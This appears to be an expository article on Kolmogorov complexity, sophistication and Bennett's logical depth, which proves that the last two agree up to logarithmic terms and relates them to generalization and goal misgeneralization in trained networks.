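# Logical depth and sophistication as predictors of which learned behaviors generalize

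## What does it mean to separate structure from randomness?

Sophistication and logical depth measure how much organization a single object contains. They come from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science that treats every object as a string of bits and measures its information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros and a record of a million coin tosses both have almost no organization, even though the second is about as irregular as a string can be. In *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, Bédard (2020) describes the objects in between as "neither completely trivial nor completely random". They have patterns as well as incidental detail. Sophistication is the length of the shortest adequate model of such an object, and logical depth is the time its shortest programs take to produce it.

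A neural network learns from a finite set of examples, which contain both regularities that hold elsewhere and accidents of the particular sample. A learned behavior should carry over to new situations if it relies on the regularities, but not if it relies on the accidents. A measure that could distinguish these two kinds of behavior in advance would help people predict what a trained network will do in untested situations.

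### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts on a fixed general-purpose computer. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats the block 0001 2,500 times. A one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is much smaller than its length. The first 10,000 binary digits of π look patternless, but a short program can compute them, so their complexity is also low.

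K seems to depend on the choice of programming language. The invariance theorem limits that dependence, and the proof is short. Suppose the shortest Java program for x is 5,000 bits long. Put in front of it a translator from Java to LISP, itself written in LISP, and the combination is a LISP description of x. Its length is 5,000 bits plus the length of the translator. Swapping the languages gives the reverse bound, so for any two general-purpose languages

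|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C,

where C depends on the two languages and not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, call the theory "inherently asymptotic" for this reason: K is informative about long strings, where C is negligible, and much less so about short ones. Shen (2014), in *Algorithmic information theory*, takes two particular strings of 15 and 11 bits and points out that it makes no sense to ask which is more complex until someone has fixed the language.

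The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x when given y. It measures how much information someone who has y still needs to produce x. If x is a random 1,000-bit number and y is three times x, each has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but K(y|x) is only the few bits needed to express "multiply by three".

### Why noise scores highest

No string has a complexity much above its own length, because a program can always contain the string and print it. Most strings come close to that limit. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than n − k bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one n-bit string in 2ᵏ has a program more than k bits shorter than the string itself. Among 1,000-bit strings, for example, fewer than one in a thousand has a program shorter than 990 bits.

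Tossing a fair coin 1,000 times almost certainly produces an incompressible string. A page of random letters therefore has higher Kolmogorov complexity (K) than a page of English of the same length, since a compressor can exploit English grammar. Shen concedes that noise has high K but contains no "information" in the everyday sense. K is the right quantity for storing or transmitting a string exactly, but it fails as a measure of organization because it combines the pattern and the noise into one total, and the noise usually accounts for most of it.

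### Describing a string in two parts

Kolmogorov suggested a way to split the sum into its parts. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs it from abstracts and recollections of his talks in the early 1970s. The description of x has two parts. The first names a finite set S of strings that contains x, and the second gives the position of x in an ordered list of S. The set is the model, and describing it takes K(S) bits. The position, or index, takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of strings in S. Such a description, which first states a model and then picks out the data from what the model allows, is called a two-part code.

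A biased coin might produce a string of 1,000 bits in which 100 are ones, scattered without any further pattern. A two-part code can describe this string. The first part describes the structure, which is the number of ones. That number lies between 0 and 1,000, so stating it takes about 10 bits. The second part describes the noise by giving the string's index in a list of all 1,000-bit strings with exactly 100 ones. There are about 2⁴⁶⁴ such strings, so the index takes about 464 bits. The two parts together take about 474 bits, compared with 1,000 for the raw string.

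Comparing this model with others of the same string shows why it is a good choice. The table is based on a known length of 1,000 and 50 ones in each half, and it omits small constants.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | about 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Strings with 100 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 |
| Strings with 50 ones in each half | 17 | 461 | 478 |
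| This string alone | 474 | 0 | 474 |

The set of all strings is too loose a model because it doesn't capture the shortage of ones. Stating the count for each half takes about 7 more bits but shortens the index by less than 4, so the total description gets longer. If all 100 ones had fallen in the first half, the same 7 bits would have shortened the index by 108 bits, to about 356.

The model in the last row contains only the string itself, including all its noise. Its total is as short as the best, so total length alone cannot rule it out. The usual remedy is to choose the shortest model among those whose totals are nearly the shortest possible, and sophistication is the length of that model.

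A string x in a set S is noise relative to S if its conditional complexity K(x|S) is close to log₂|S|, meaning that even given S, x has no description much shorter than its index in the set. Most 1,000-bit strings with 100 ones meet this condition, but 100 ones followed by 900 zeros does not, because a program much shorter than the 464-bit index can print it. Grünwald and Vitányi use this kind of case to show that a model can suit most members of a set and still be a poor model for a particular one.

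The minimum description length principle, or MDL, turns the two-part code into a method of learning. Jorma Rissanen introduced it in 1978. Given data D and a list of candidate hypotheses H, choose the hypothesis that minimizes

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number that describe the data with its help. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, L(D|H) is −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the hypothesis makes likely are cheap to describe. Grünwald illustrates the trade-off with curve fitting. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point of a noisy sample exactly, but its coefficients take many bits to state, and it fits new points from the same source badly. A straight line is cheap to state and may leave large errors to encode. The shortest total usually belongs to something in between.

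Practical MDL uses restricted description languages instead of general programs because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every string. Grünwald admits that any restricted language will miss some regularities. For neural networks, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) identifies one term of the sum, L(D|H), with the cross-entropy loss that standard training minimizes. A good value for the other term, L(H), the description length of the network, is missing.

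### Which accidents matter

A test of a trained system is in-distribution when its inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution generalization is performance on inputs of a kind that did not occur in training. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, caution that the label "out-of-distribution" does not specify what changed. The change may be in the starting positions, the observations, the way the world responds to actions, or the rewards.

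Goal misgeneralization is a failure out of distribution in which a system competently pursues a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training, rather than simply acting incompetently. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that it can happen even when every reward given in training was correct. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe a simulated mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training the cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. If the cheese is moved, a mouse that learned the corner goal runs skillfully to an empty corner. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that an agent that learned to collect a coin at a fixed spot can fail in the same way.

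The mouse example shows that a measure of structure does not necessarily predict whether a learned behavior will persist, because training data can contain two kinds of accident. One is the scatter of individual examples, like the positions of the 100 ones, which two-part codes are well suited to setting aside. The other is a regularity that holds throughout training and fails elsewhere. The position of the cheese is an accident to the designer of the mazes, but it is a real pattern in the training set. A good compressor would exploit it, and any two-part code for those mazes would put "the cheese is in the corner" in the model rather than the noise.

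So a preference for structure over noise favors the intended goal only when combined with something else, perhaps a difference in length between the two goals or training data on which they lead to different behavior. Without such data, goal misgeneralization is a general risk. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that it may result from training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals.

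### Data, weights, behavior and goals

People often call a learned system "simple" or "complex" without specifying what has that property. It could be any of at least four things, and their measured complexity can differ greatly.

In training data, structure and noise keep their original meaning, with the whole dataset as the string. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, contrast configuration files full of randomly generated keys with the inner workings of an algorithm. The files are long to describe and offer almost nothing to learn, whereas a model can pick up reusable parts from the algorithm. Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing time can extract from data. They state explicitly that it does not guarantee generalization to any specific new task, since the extracted structure may be irrelevant there.

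The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are a second candidate. Finzi and colleagues warn that the size of the file that stores the weights can greatly overestimate the information in them, especially for a large model trained on little data. Counting only large or nonzero weights can underestimate it, because a numerically small weight can carry a lot of information in its later digits. In principle, according to *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, a network could store an entire corpus of text in a single weight. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends MDL to networks in a way that accounts for their redundancy, the fact that many settings of the weights do equally well.

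That redundancy is a reason to study a network's behavior, meaning the function from inputs to outputs, rather than its weights. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied networks that take 7 bits as input and output 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so a list of 128 answers fully describes a network's behavior, even though a network with ten layers of 40 units has more than ten thousand weights. They estimated the complexity of each function by how well its 128-bit list compresses. Training data can leave much of this list undetermined. If the data gives the correct answers for 64 of the inputs, 2⁶⁴ different functions fit it perfectly, and they differ only on the other 64 inputs.

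In one limiting case, the size of a network's weights can be related to the complexity of its behavior. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights of fixed precision. The smallest total weight size that lets such a network compute a function f grows in proportion to K(f)/log₂ K(f), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. But the theorem concerns the smallest network that computes f, and ordinary training may stop at a much larger one.

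The goal is the hardest of the four to pin down. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat it as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent can take. A reward function can be very short even when the behavior it rewards, such as finding a route through any maze, is intricate. Shah and colleagues define a goal more loosely, as any task that the system's behavior can be viewed as performing well. Under their definition, several goals can fit the same behavior, and the system need not represent any of them internally. A goal's length then depends partly on the observer's description, and the network may contain nothing of that length.

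An algorithm can raise the complexity of its input by at most a constant, which Shen presents as a basic property of K. Training is an algorithm that turns data and a random seed into weights, and running the network is an algorithm that turns weights into behavior. Up to constants, the behavior is therefore no more complex than the weights, and the weights are no more complex than the data and seed combined. Neither bound holds in reverse. For example, a network can train on terabytes of text and learn to answer "yes" to everything. The bounds don't cover goals, because different goals can fit the same data. In mazes where the cheese is always in the corner, "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese" produce the same data, and they can produce the same weights and behavior too.

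## How does sophistication measure structure?

The sophistication of a string of bits is the length of its shortest adequate model. The string can encode a dataset, a network's weights or a table of the network's behavior. To look for that model, Kolmogorov fixed a maximum length for the description of a set, then looked for the smallest set containing the string that could be described within that length.

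### Kolmogorov's structure function

Let x be a string and i a budget in bits. Among all finite sets that contain x and have complexity at most i, take the smallest. The logarithm of its size is the value of the structure function at i:

h_x(i) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ i }.

A larger budget allows more detailed models, so the function never rises. For the biased-coin string from the previous section, which has 1,000 bits including 100 ones, the function's values are roughly as follows.

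| Budget for the model | A good model within the budget | Index | Total | Excess over K(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All 1,000-bit strings | 1,000 | 1,000 | 526 |
| 3 | Strings with fewer than 128 ones | 545 | 548 | 74 |
| 10 | Strings with exactly 100 ones | 464 | 474 | 0 |
| 110 | One part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the strings with 100 ones | 364 | 474 | 0 |
| 474 | This string alone | 0 | 474 | 0 |

The 3-bit model uses only the first three of the count's ten binary digits, which narrows the count to between 0 and 127. To construct the 110-bit model, we list the strings with 100 ones in order, divide the list into 2¹⁰⁰ equal parts and name the part that contains x.

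No two-part code can be shorter than K(x), up to a constant, so a plot of index length j against budget i never goes below the line i + j = 474. The curve starts far above this line, reaches it at a budget of 10 bits and then follows it to the end. Along the line, each bit added to the model shortens the index by one bit, because the added bits only describe noise. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, identify this stretch with overfitting and the part above the line with underfitting.

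The model at which the curve first reaches the line is the minimal sufficient statistic. The term comes from statistics, where a sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything relevant in a sample. The model's complexity is the sophistication of x, here about 10 bits, and the other 464 bits of K(x) are noise.

Most theorems in this area hold only up to a logarithmic margin, meaning some fixed multiple of log₂ n for strings of n bits, and those 10 bits are about the size of log₂ 1,000. At that precision, a biased coin produces strings as unsophisticated as those of a fair one. In the abstract of a 1974 talk, which Semenov and colleagues translate, Kolmogorov calls any string without a short description random in a "negative" sense. He reserves positive, probabilistic randomness for strings like these, whose curve reaches the line early.

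### Why the model must always halt

Moshe Koppel, who introduced the word "sophistication" in the 1980s, used programs as models instead of sets. Antunes and Fortnow later simplified his definition, and Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, restate their version. Apart from a choice between two nearly equal variants of Kolmogorov complexity, it is

soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p halts on every input, p(d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }.

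Here p is the model, d is the input that picks out x, and c is the significance level, the number of extra bits allowed. For the biased coin, p takes an index and prints the string at that position in the list of strings with 100 ones. Koppel thought of the outputs of p as the class of strings that share the structure of x.

Without the condition that p halts on every input, every string would have a sophistication of about zero, as Gács, Tromp and Vitányi report in *Algorithmic Statistics*. We could let p be an interpreter, a program that runs any program it is given, and let d be the shortest program for x. Their combined length is K(x) plus a constant, and the interpreter has the same length whatever x is. The condition rules out the interpreter because some of the programs it might receive run forever.

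Sets have the same loophole. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) considers the set of all strings with complexity at most K(x). A short program can list its members by running all programs of at most K(x) bits in parallel and collecting their outputs. The set has roughly 2^K(x) members and x is typical of them, so if this program counted, the set would be a trivial model for any string x. But nobody watching the program run can tell when it has listed the last member. K(S) therefore counts only programs that print all of S and then stop. For this set, such a program needs about K(x) bits, because it has to contain the information about when to stop.

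Very regular and very random strings both have sophistication near zero. A string of a million zeros has a complexity of about 20 bits, the number needed to state its length, and the set containing only this string is a model of about the same complexity. In general, sophistication cannot exceed K(x) by more than a constant, because a program that ignores its input and prints x can always serve as the model.

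A record of a million coin tosses has a complexity of about a million bits, so that cap doesn't usefully limit its sophistication. But describing the set of all million-bit strings takes only about 20 bits, and an index into the set takes a million. The total is close to K(x), so the sophistication is again at most about 20 bits. The zeros have low sophistication because there is almost nothing to describe, and the coin tosses do because nearly all of their description is the index. Joining the two kinds of string changes little because, as Vereshchagin and Shen point out, a random half followed by a half of zeros is a typical member of the set of all strings that end in that many zeros.

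A short program prints the first million binary digits of π, so the cap at K(x) gives them a low score too. High sophistication requires a long model, so a pattern that looks intricate but follows a short rule scores low.

### Other definitions and how far they agree

Switching between sets and programs adds little to the length of a description. Given a set S, a program can take a number d and print the member of S at position d, wrapping around if d is too large, so that the program halts on every input. Given an always-halting program p and an input length, the outputs of p on all inputs of that length form a finite set. This second conversion would fail for a program that sometimes ran forever, because the list of outputs might never be complete.

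A probability distribution can also serve as the model, in place of a set. A computable distribution P takes K(P) bits to describe, and a standard code then identifies x in about −log₂ P(x) bits. A set is the special case in which all members are equally likely. Conversely, at most 2ᵏ strings can have probability at least 2⁻ᵏ under P, so the set of those strings can replace P with little change in description length.

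The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd arrived at a similar measure, effective complexity. They added the complexity of P to its entropy H(P), the average number of bits needed to identify an outcome. In the form that Antunes and colleagues give, P is a good model for x if

K(P) + H(P) ≤ K(x) + c and −log₂ P(x) ≤ H(P) + c,

and the effective complexity of x is the complexity of the simplest good model. The second condition excludes distributions under which x would be a freak outcome. Adding the two inequalities gives K(P) − log₂ P(x) ≤ K(x) + 2c, so every good model yields a two-part code with at most 2c bits to spare.

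Antunes and colleagues collect results showing that all these versions agree up to logarithmic terms. That is, their curves of sophistication against significance level stay within a logarithmic distance of each other, allowing a small shift in both coordinates. Two versions can still give very different values at the same significance level, because a small change in that level can change sophistication by nearly the whole length of the string. For effective complexity, Gell-Mann and Lloyd did not fix the precision c, and they suggested limiting the computing time of the program for P, but the agreement holds for versions with no such limit.

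Antunes and Fortnow introduced coarse sophistication in response to this instability, as *m-sophistication* (2010) notes. It charges for the extra bits instead of fixing their number in advance:

csoph(x) = min over c of ( soph_c(x) + c ).

The biased-coin string still scores about 10, because the 3-bit model would save 7 bits of model but add 74 bits of excess. For any n-bit string x, the model that contains only x scores about K(x), and the set of all n-bit strings scores about n − K(x). The smaller score is at most n/2, so coarse sophistication never exceeds about half the string's length. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) compares coarse sophistication with a "naive" variant, which requires only that x be typical of the model and ignores total code length. The two differ by at most a logarithmic term, which is surprising because typicality looks like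 the weaker requirement.

### Shortest code, likelihood and typicality

The explanation is a theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi about model selection. Suppose a model may cost at most i bits. A statistician could choose the set S by any of these rules:

- **Shortest code:** minimize the total K(S) + log₂|S|.
- **Maximum likelihood:** take the smallest set, since drawing at random from S produces x with probability 1/|S|.
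- **Typicality:** minimize the randomness deficiency log₂|S| − K(x|S), the number of bits by which x is easier to describe than most members of S.

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the best values under these rules trace the same curve. Writing λ_x(i) for the shortest total and β_x(i) for the smallest deficiency within the budget,

β_x(i) = h_x(i) + i − K(x) = λ_x(i) − K(x),

up to a logarithmic margin in both the budget and the value. The last column of the table above therefore also measures how atypical the string is of each model. The 3-bit model shows this directly. Given the set of strings with fewer than 128 ones, describing x takes 7 more bits for the count and 464 for the index, or 471 in all. Most members of the set need about 545. The deficiency is 74 bits, the same as the excess length of the code.

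The equality isn't obvious, because a string can be typical of a needlessly complex model. For example, if x and y are unrelated random 1,000-bit strings, x is typical of the set of all 1,000-bit strings except y. But describing that set takes about 1,000 bits, because the description has to specify y, so the two-part code for x is about twice as long as necessary.

The main step of the proof shows that such bloat can always be removed. Suppose S contains k bits of information that x does not determine. Starting from x, one can list every set that contains x and has the same size and complexity as S. If that list were short, the position of S in it would identify S in fewer than k bits, so the list must have about 2ᵏ entries. Few strings belong to so many such sets, and one can group these strings into new sets of the same size as S that take k fewer bits to describe. One of these new sets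 contains x. In the example, the new set puts y back and so contains all 1,000-bit strings.

This result lets a scientist look for a model with low deficiency by minimizing description length, which can be measured. The data are typical of such a model, so no simple regularity remains unexplained. No algorithm can compute the deficiency itself. A search for short descriptions of x given S can show that the deficiency is larger than it seemed, but in general no search can confirm that it is small. Two scientists with rival models can still each produce a program that prints a set containing x, and compare program length plus log₂|S|. Vereshchagin and Vitányi describe an idealized search that runs all programs within the budget in parallel and keeps the one with the smallest total so far. The choice changes only finitely often and ends on a model for which x is nearly as typical as the budget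 allows, though nobody can know when that has happened. At every stage, the current total is an upper bound on K(x) plus the deficiency.

The result holds for every individual string, not just with high probability. It also does not require the process that generated the data to be among the models. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of 100,000 tosses of a fair coin that all come up zero, where the fair coin is the true source but a bad model of the data.

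The same case shows why the second part of the code has to be the full index. A record of all zeros compresses to a few bits under any model, so minimizing K(S) + K(x|S) would not distinguish a fair coin from one that always lands on zero. If the second part has length −log₂ P(x) instead, the record takes 100,000 bits under the fair-coin model and none under the other.

The theorem supports MDL as a way to describe the data in hand, but it doesn't cover inputs of a new kind, so it doesn't guarantee generalization. It does cover a kind of prediction, in which a set S is used to predict x bit by bit. At each step, the predicted probability of a one is the share of the members of S matching the bits so far that continue with a one. The total logarithmic loss over the string is exactly log₂|S|, so the smallest set is also the best predictor. But whoever chose S had already seen all of x, and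 Vereshchagin and Shen list the forecasting of new data, such as next month's oil prices, among the things their simple scheme ignores. Vereshchagin and Vitányi are also modest about practice. Their models can be arbitrary programs, unlike the families that statisticians use, and they call their results "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world".

### Strings that are nearly all structure

None of the examples so far has high sophistication. Kolmogorov asked whether some strings have no simple model. A counting argument shows that such strings exist, although nobody can prove that a particular string has high sophistication.

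Ignoring logarithmic margins, there are about 2³⁰⁰ sets of 1,000-bit strings with complexity at most 300 bits and at most 2⁶⁰⁰ members. Together they cover at most about 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Let u be the first 1,000-bit string, in alphabetical order, that none of these sets contains.

The string u has a short description based on the slowest program of at most 300 bits that eventually halts. Running that program and counting its steps gives a time limit. Any program of at most 300 bits that hasn't halted by then never will, so running them all for that many steps produces all the sets, and u is the first string that none of them contains. Specifying the slowest program takes up nearly all of the description's length, so K(u) is about 300 bits.

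Every model of u that can be described in at most 300 bits has more than 2⁶⁰⁰ members, so picking out u takes an index of more than 600 bits, and the whole code is at least twice as long as K(u). An adequate model therefore takes about K(u) bits to describe. By this definition, almost all of the information in u is structure rather than noise.

Some n-bit strings have a sophistication of almost n bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the structure function can take essentially any shape that falls by at least one bit per bit of budget until it reaches zero and never rises. Vereshchagin and Shen call the extreme cases antistochastic. Such a string has only crude models until the budget reaches K(x), where the curve drops sharply. Any K(x) of its bits, together with a logarithmic amount of advice, are enough to recover the whole string.

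The construction of u depended on the running time of the slowest short program. Anyone with that number could decide which programs of up to 300 bits eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and no single algorithm can solve it for programs of every length. An argument in Vereshchagin and Shen's survey shows that the dependence on the halting problem is unavoidable.

Let k = K(x), and suppose a parallel run of all programs lists the strings of complexity at most k as it finds them. If about 2ʲ of the roughly 2ᵏ strings come after x, we can divide the list into blocks of 2ʲ strings and use the block containing x as a model. The model takes about k − j bits to describe, and the index of x within it takes j bits. This two-part description is nearly as short as possible, so the sophistication of x is at most about k − j. If x has high sophistication, it must therefore be close to the end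 of the list. Someone who has x can run the listing until x appears and then knows that only about 2ʲ strings are missing. This determines the leading k − j bits of the total count, which is enough to solve the halting problem for programs of up to about k − j bits.

The converse fails, because a string can contain a lot of information about halting and still have low sophistication. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of the slowest halting program of at most n bits, treated as a string. It contains about n bits of information about halting, but it is incompressible. It is therefore typical of the set of all strings of its length, and its sophistication is near zero.

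This link with halting raises a doubt about what the minimal model contains. A survey that Semenov and colleagues quote suggests that the minimal model of the Mona Lisa would describe the painting "up to brush strokes". Vereshchagin and Shen consider a similar example, an old, scratched sound recording. Ideally the model would contain the music and the general character of the noise, and the index would contain the particular scratches. They prove that where the curve drops steeply to the line at i bits, the model contains essentially the same information as the number of strings with complexity at most i. Two different recordings could therefore have the same minimal model. The model's length is still well defined for each recording, but the model need not describe anything a listener would recognize as music. One proposed fix is to accept a set as a model only if a short program that always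 halts can compute it from x. Sophistication can be much larger under that restriction.

### Why experiments should not produce them

A random process is very unlikely to produce a highly sophisticated string. For any fixed string v, the ​probability that a short coin-tossing program outputs a string containing d or more bits of information about v is at most about 2⁻ᵈ, roughly the chance of guessing d bits correctly. Highly sophisticated strings all contain information about the halting problem. Vereshchagin and Shen use these facts to show that the probability of producing an n-bit string whose adequate models are all longer than α bits is below 2^−α, up to a factor polynomial in n. That factor offsets a logarithmic number of bits of α. If α exceeds this margin by 100 bits, the bound is about one in 10³⁰.

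A fixed program that halts on every input cannot add much sophistication to a string. If the string has a simple model, so does the output. Leonid Levin found early results on the structure function while answering a question from Kolmogorov, but never published them because he did not believe that strings with much information about halting "could exist in the world".

The bound depends on the generator. A process that takes m bits to describe could have information about halting built into it, which weakens the bound by a factor of up to 2ᵐ. Vereshchagin and Vitányi therefore expect strings without simple models to be common when a complex process yields only a small sample. When the sample is large relative to the complexity of the process, they expect the curve to reach the line early. The bound also does not hold for the repaired definition. Antunes and colleagues cite a result that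 some statistical experiments produce strings of high sophistication in that sense with non-negligible probability.

Under the original definition, a string drawn from a source with a description of m bits almost certainly has a sophistication of at most about m. If the laws of physics are short and computable, and chance supplies the rest, then every genome and every library is a sample from a source with a short description, so its sophistication would be small. The definition doesn't limit how long a model may take to run, so the model could consist of the laws and the starting conditions, with all of history left to the index. A library would then differ from a record of coin tosses in its logical depth, which measures the amount of computation that separates a string from its shortest description.

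## How does logical depth measure structure, and why does it agree with sophistication?

A short program can take an enormous time to run. Kolmogorov remarked on this in 1965, at the end of the paper that set out his complexity measure, and announced a study of how the shortest program for a string lengthens as the permitted computing time shrinks. According to Semenov and colleagues, he never published it. Leonard Adleman gave a small example in 1979. A random number about the size of 2¹³⁶ + 1 has no short description. The number 2¹³⁶ + 1 has one and is easy to compute from it. Its largest prime factor also has a short description, but computing the factor's digits requires factoring a 41-digit number.

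Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, had by then turned the idea into a measure of organization.

### The most plausible history of an object

Bennett treated every program that prints an object x as a hypothesis about where x came from. Shorter programs require fewer arbitrary assumptions. Coin tosses produce a particular program of k bits with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a program that is 10 bits longer is about a thousand times less probable. An object is deep if every plausible program that prints it takes a long time to run.

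Bennett held that a program is no less plausible as a hypothesis because it runs slowly, just as a scientific theory is no less plausible because its predictions take long deductions to work out. If no program of comparable length produces x quickly, then x contains evidence of a long history. His example was DNA, whose sequence of bases he thought was most probably the product of very long evolution.

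Bennett rejected defining a string's depth as the running time of its shortest program because that value is unstable. Suppose the shortest program for some 1,000-bit string has 995 bits and runs for a billion years, while a program that contains the string and prints it has 1,003 bits and finishes at once. The string's depth would be a billion years only because the slow program is 8 bits shorter. If the slow program needed 10 more bits in another programming language and the printing program did not, the depth would fall to almost nothing.

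So the definition needs a margin. At significance level c, the logical depth of x is the running time of the fastest program within c bits of the shortest:

depth_c(x) = min { time(p) : p outputs x and |p| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The string above is deep only at significance levels c below 8. A string with a slow 300-bit program and no fast program under 1,000 bits stays deep up to a significance level of about 700. The blog post *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) says that running time measures how nontrivial an object is, and describes significance as the "certifier" of that nontriviality. At significance level c, any faster explanation is more than c bits longer, and therefore less probable by a factor of more than 2ᶜ.

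Bennett's own final definition instead uses the fastest program p for x that no other program can shorten by more than c bits, that is, K(p) ≥ |p| − c. A program that fails this test contains unexplained regularities. Every program within c bits of the shortest one for x passes, up to a constant, because a much shorter description of p would also be a much shorter description of x. The two definitions can give different numbers of steps, but Antunes and colleagues explain that they agree closely once running times are converted into program lengths, so the simpler one is enough for comparing depth with sophistication.

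A string of zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it quickly, and a random string is also shallow because its shortest program does little more than print it.

### The slow-growth law

A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with small probability. Bennett called this the slow-growth law and used a bottle of sterile nutrient to illustrate what it might add to physics. Bacteria placed in the bottle multiply, and the free energy falls, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. The free energy would also fall if the nutrient turned into bacteria without any bacteria to start with, so the second law doesn't explain why this never happens. Bennett suggested that organization can increase only slowly, for example over geological time.

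The law is less obvious than it looks, because an object can be deep even if some program produces it quickly. Suppose x is shallow, with a fast program of 1,000 bits that is also about its shortest, and a fast process turns x into y. Running the program and then the process produces y quickly. But if y has a slow program of only 500 bits, this 1,000-bit route is too long to count as a plausible history of y, and y might still be deep.

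Bienvenu and Porter (2024), in *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*, close the gap with a short proof that uses all the strings the process turns into y. Suppose a random program has a probability of at most 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ of producing y quickly. One fast way to produce y is to run a random fast program and apply the process to its output. The string x contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to the probability of reaching y this way, at least one part in 2⁴⁰⁰ of the total. A code can therefore single out x among the strings that lead to y in 400 bits. Adding these to the slow 500-bit program for y gives a 900-bit description of x. But the shortest description of x has 1,000 bits, so y cannot be that deep.

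A process that tosses coins is equivalent to a deterministic process that receives x and a record of the tosses. The tosses almost never make this input deep, because a fast program for x followed by a literal copy of the tosses is nearly the shortest description of both.

The law has a cleaner form for infinite sequences. An infinite sequence is deep if, under every computable time limit, the shortest program for its first n bits is longer than K by an amount that grows without bound. *Relativized depth* (2021) lists the main facts: computable sequences and random ones are shallow, the halting problem is deep, and if a process that always finishes can compute a deep sequence from Y, then Y is deep too. Bienvenu and Porter prove that an algorithm with access to random bits has probability zero of computing a deep sequence, even with unlimited time. The probability is positive if the sequence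 only has to be deep for one fixed time limit, since the algorithm can run past that limit. *Feasible Depth* proves versions of the slow-growth law for much weaker machines.

### Converting running time into program length

Depth is a number of steps and sophistication is a number of bits, so comparing them requires a conversion. Step counts also depend on the computer. Semenov and colleagues suggest this dependence may have been one reason Kolmogorov dropped the subject. Another possible reason is that questions about moderate time limits quickly lead to P versus NP, the open problem of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

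The Busy Beaver function B(n) is the longest running time of any halting program of at most n bits. Its inverse converts a number of steps N into the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long before halting:

bb(N) = min { |q| : q halts after at least N steps }.

A program that counts to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ needs only the number 1,000 and an instruction to count, so bb(2¹⁰⁰⁰) is at most about 10 bits plus a constant. Replacing N by 2ᴺ adds only another constant because, as Bédard explains, for any computable function f, a short program can run the slowest i-bit program, count its steps and then continue for f of that number. For the same reason, switching from one computer to another changes bb(N) by at most a constant.

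The converted depth of x, written depthᵇᵇ_c(x), is bb(depth_c(x)). It never exceeds K(x), because the shortest program for x has length K(x) and runs for at least depth_c(x) steps.

### Why the two measures agree

Antunes and colleagues prove that the converted depth and the sophistication of a string are the same up to logarithmic terms. For some constant e and all sufficiently long strings x of n bits,

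depthᵇᵇ_{c + e log n}(x) ≤ soph_c(x) + e log n,

soph_{c + e log n}(x) ≤ depthᵇᵇ_c(x) + e log n.

The proof of the first inequality starts with a good two-part code: a program p that halts on every input, and an input d that makes p print x. Joined together, p and d form a nearly shortest program for x. To bound its running time, we can run p on every input of the same length as d and record the number of steps in the slowest run. This search is guaranteed to finish only because p halts on every input. The number of steps depends only on p and the length of d, so describing it takes |p| bits plus a logarithmic term. The joined program therefore runs no longer than some program of about |p| bits, as the inequality requires.

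The second inequality holds because a fast program for x can be used to build a simple model of x. Suppose a program of k bits prints x and takes no longer than some halting program of l bits. Run all k-bit programs in parallel and list their outputs in order of running time. Run all l-bit programs alongside them, and put a marker in the list whenever one of these halts. Since x appears before the last marker, it lies in a segment that ends with a marker. The strings in that segment are the model. There are at most 2ˡ markers, so l bits are enough to identify the segment. A program that prints the segment is certain to halt, because it stops at the segment's closing marker, which does appear.

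The two-part code also has to be short. If the segment contains 2ʲ strings, the index of x takes j bits. The whole list has at most 2ᵏ strings, so it has at most 2ᵏ⁻ʲ segments of that size, and k − j bits are enough to identify one of them. The model and index together take about k bits, the same as the program at the start. If k = 1,000 and the segment contains 2⁸⁰⁰ strings, it is one of at most 2²⁰⁰ segments of that size, so the model takes 200 bits and the index takes 800.

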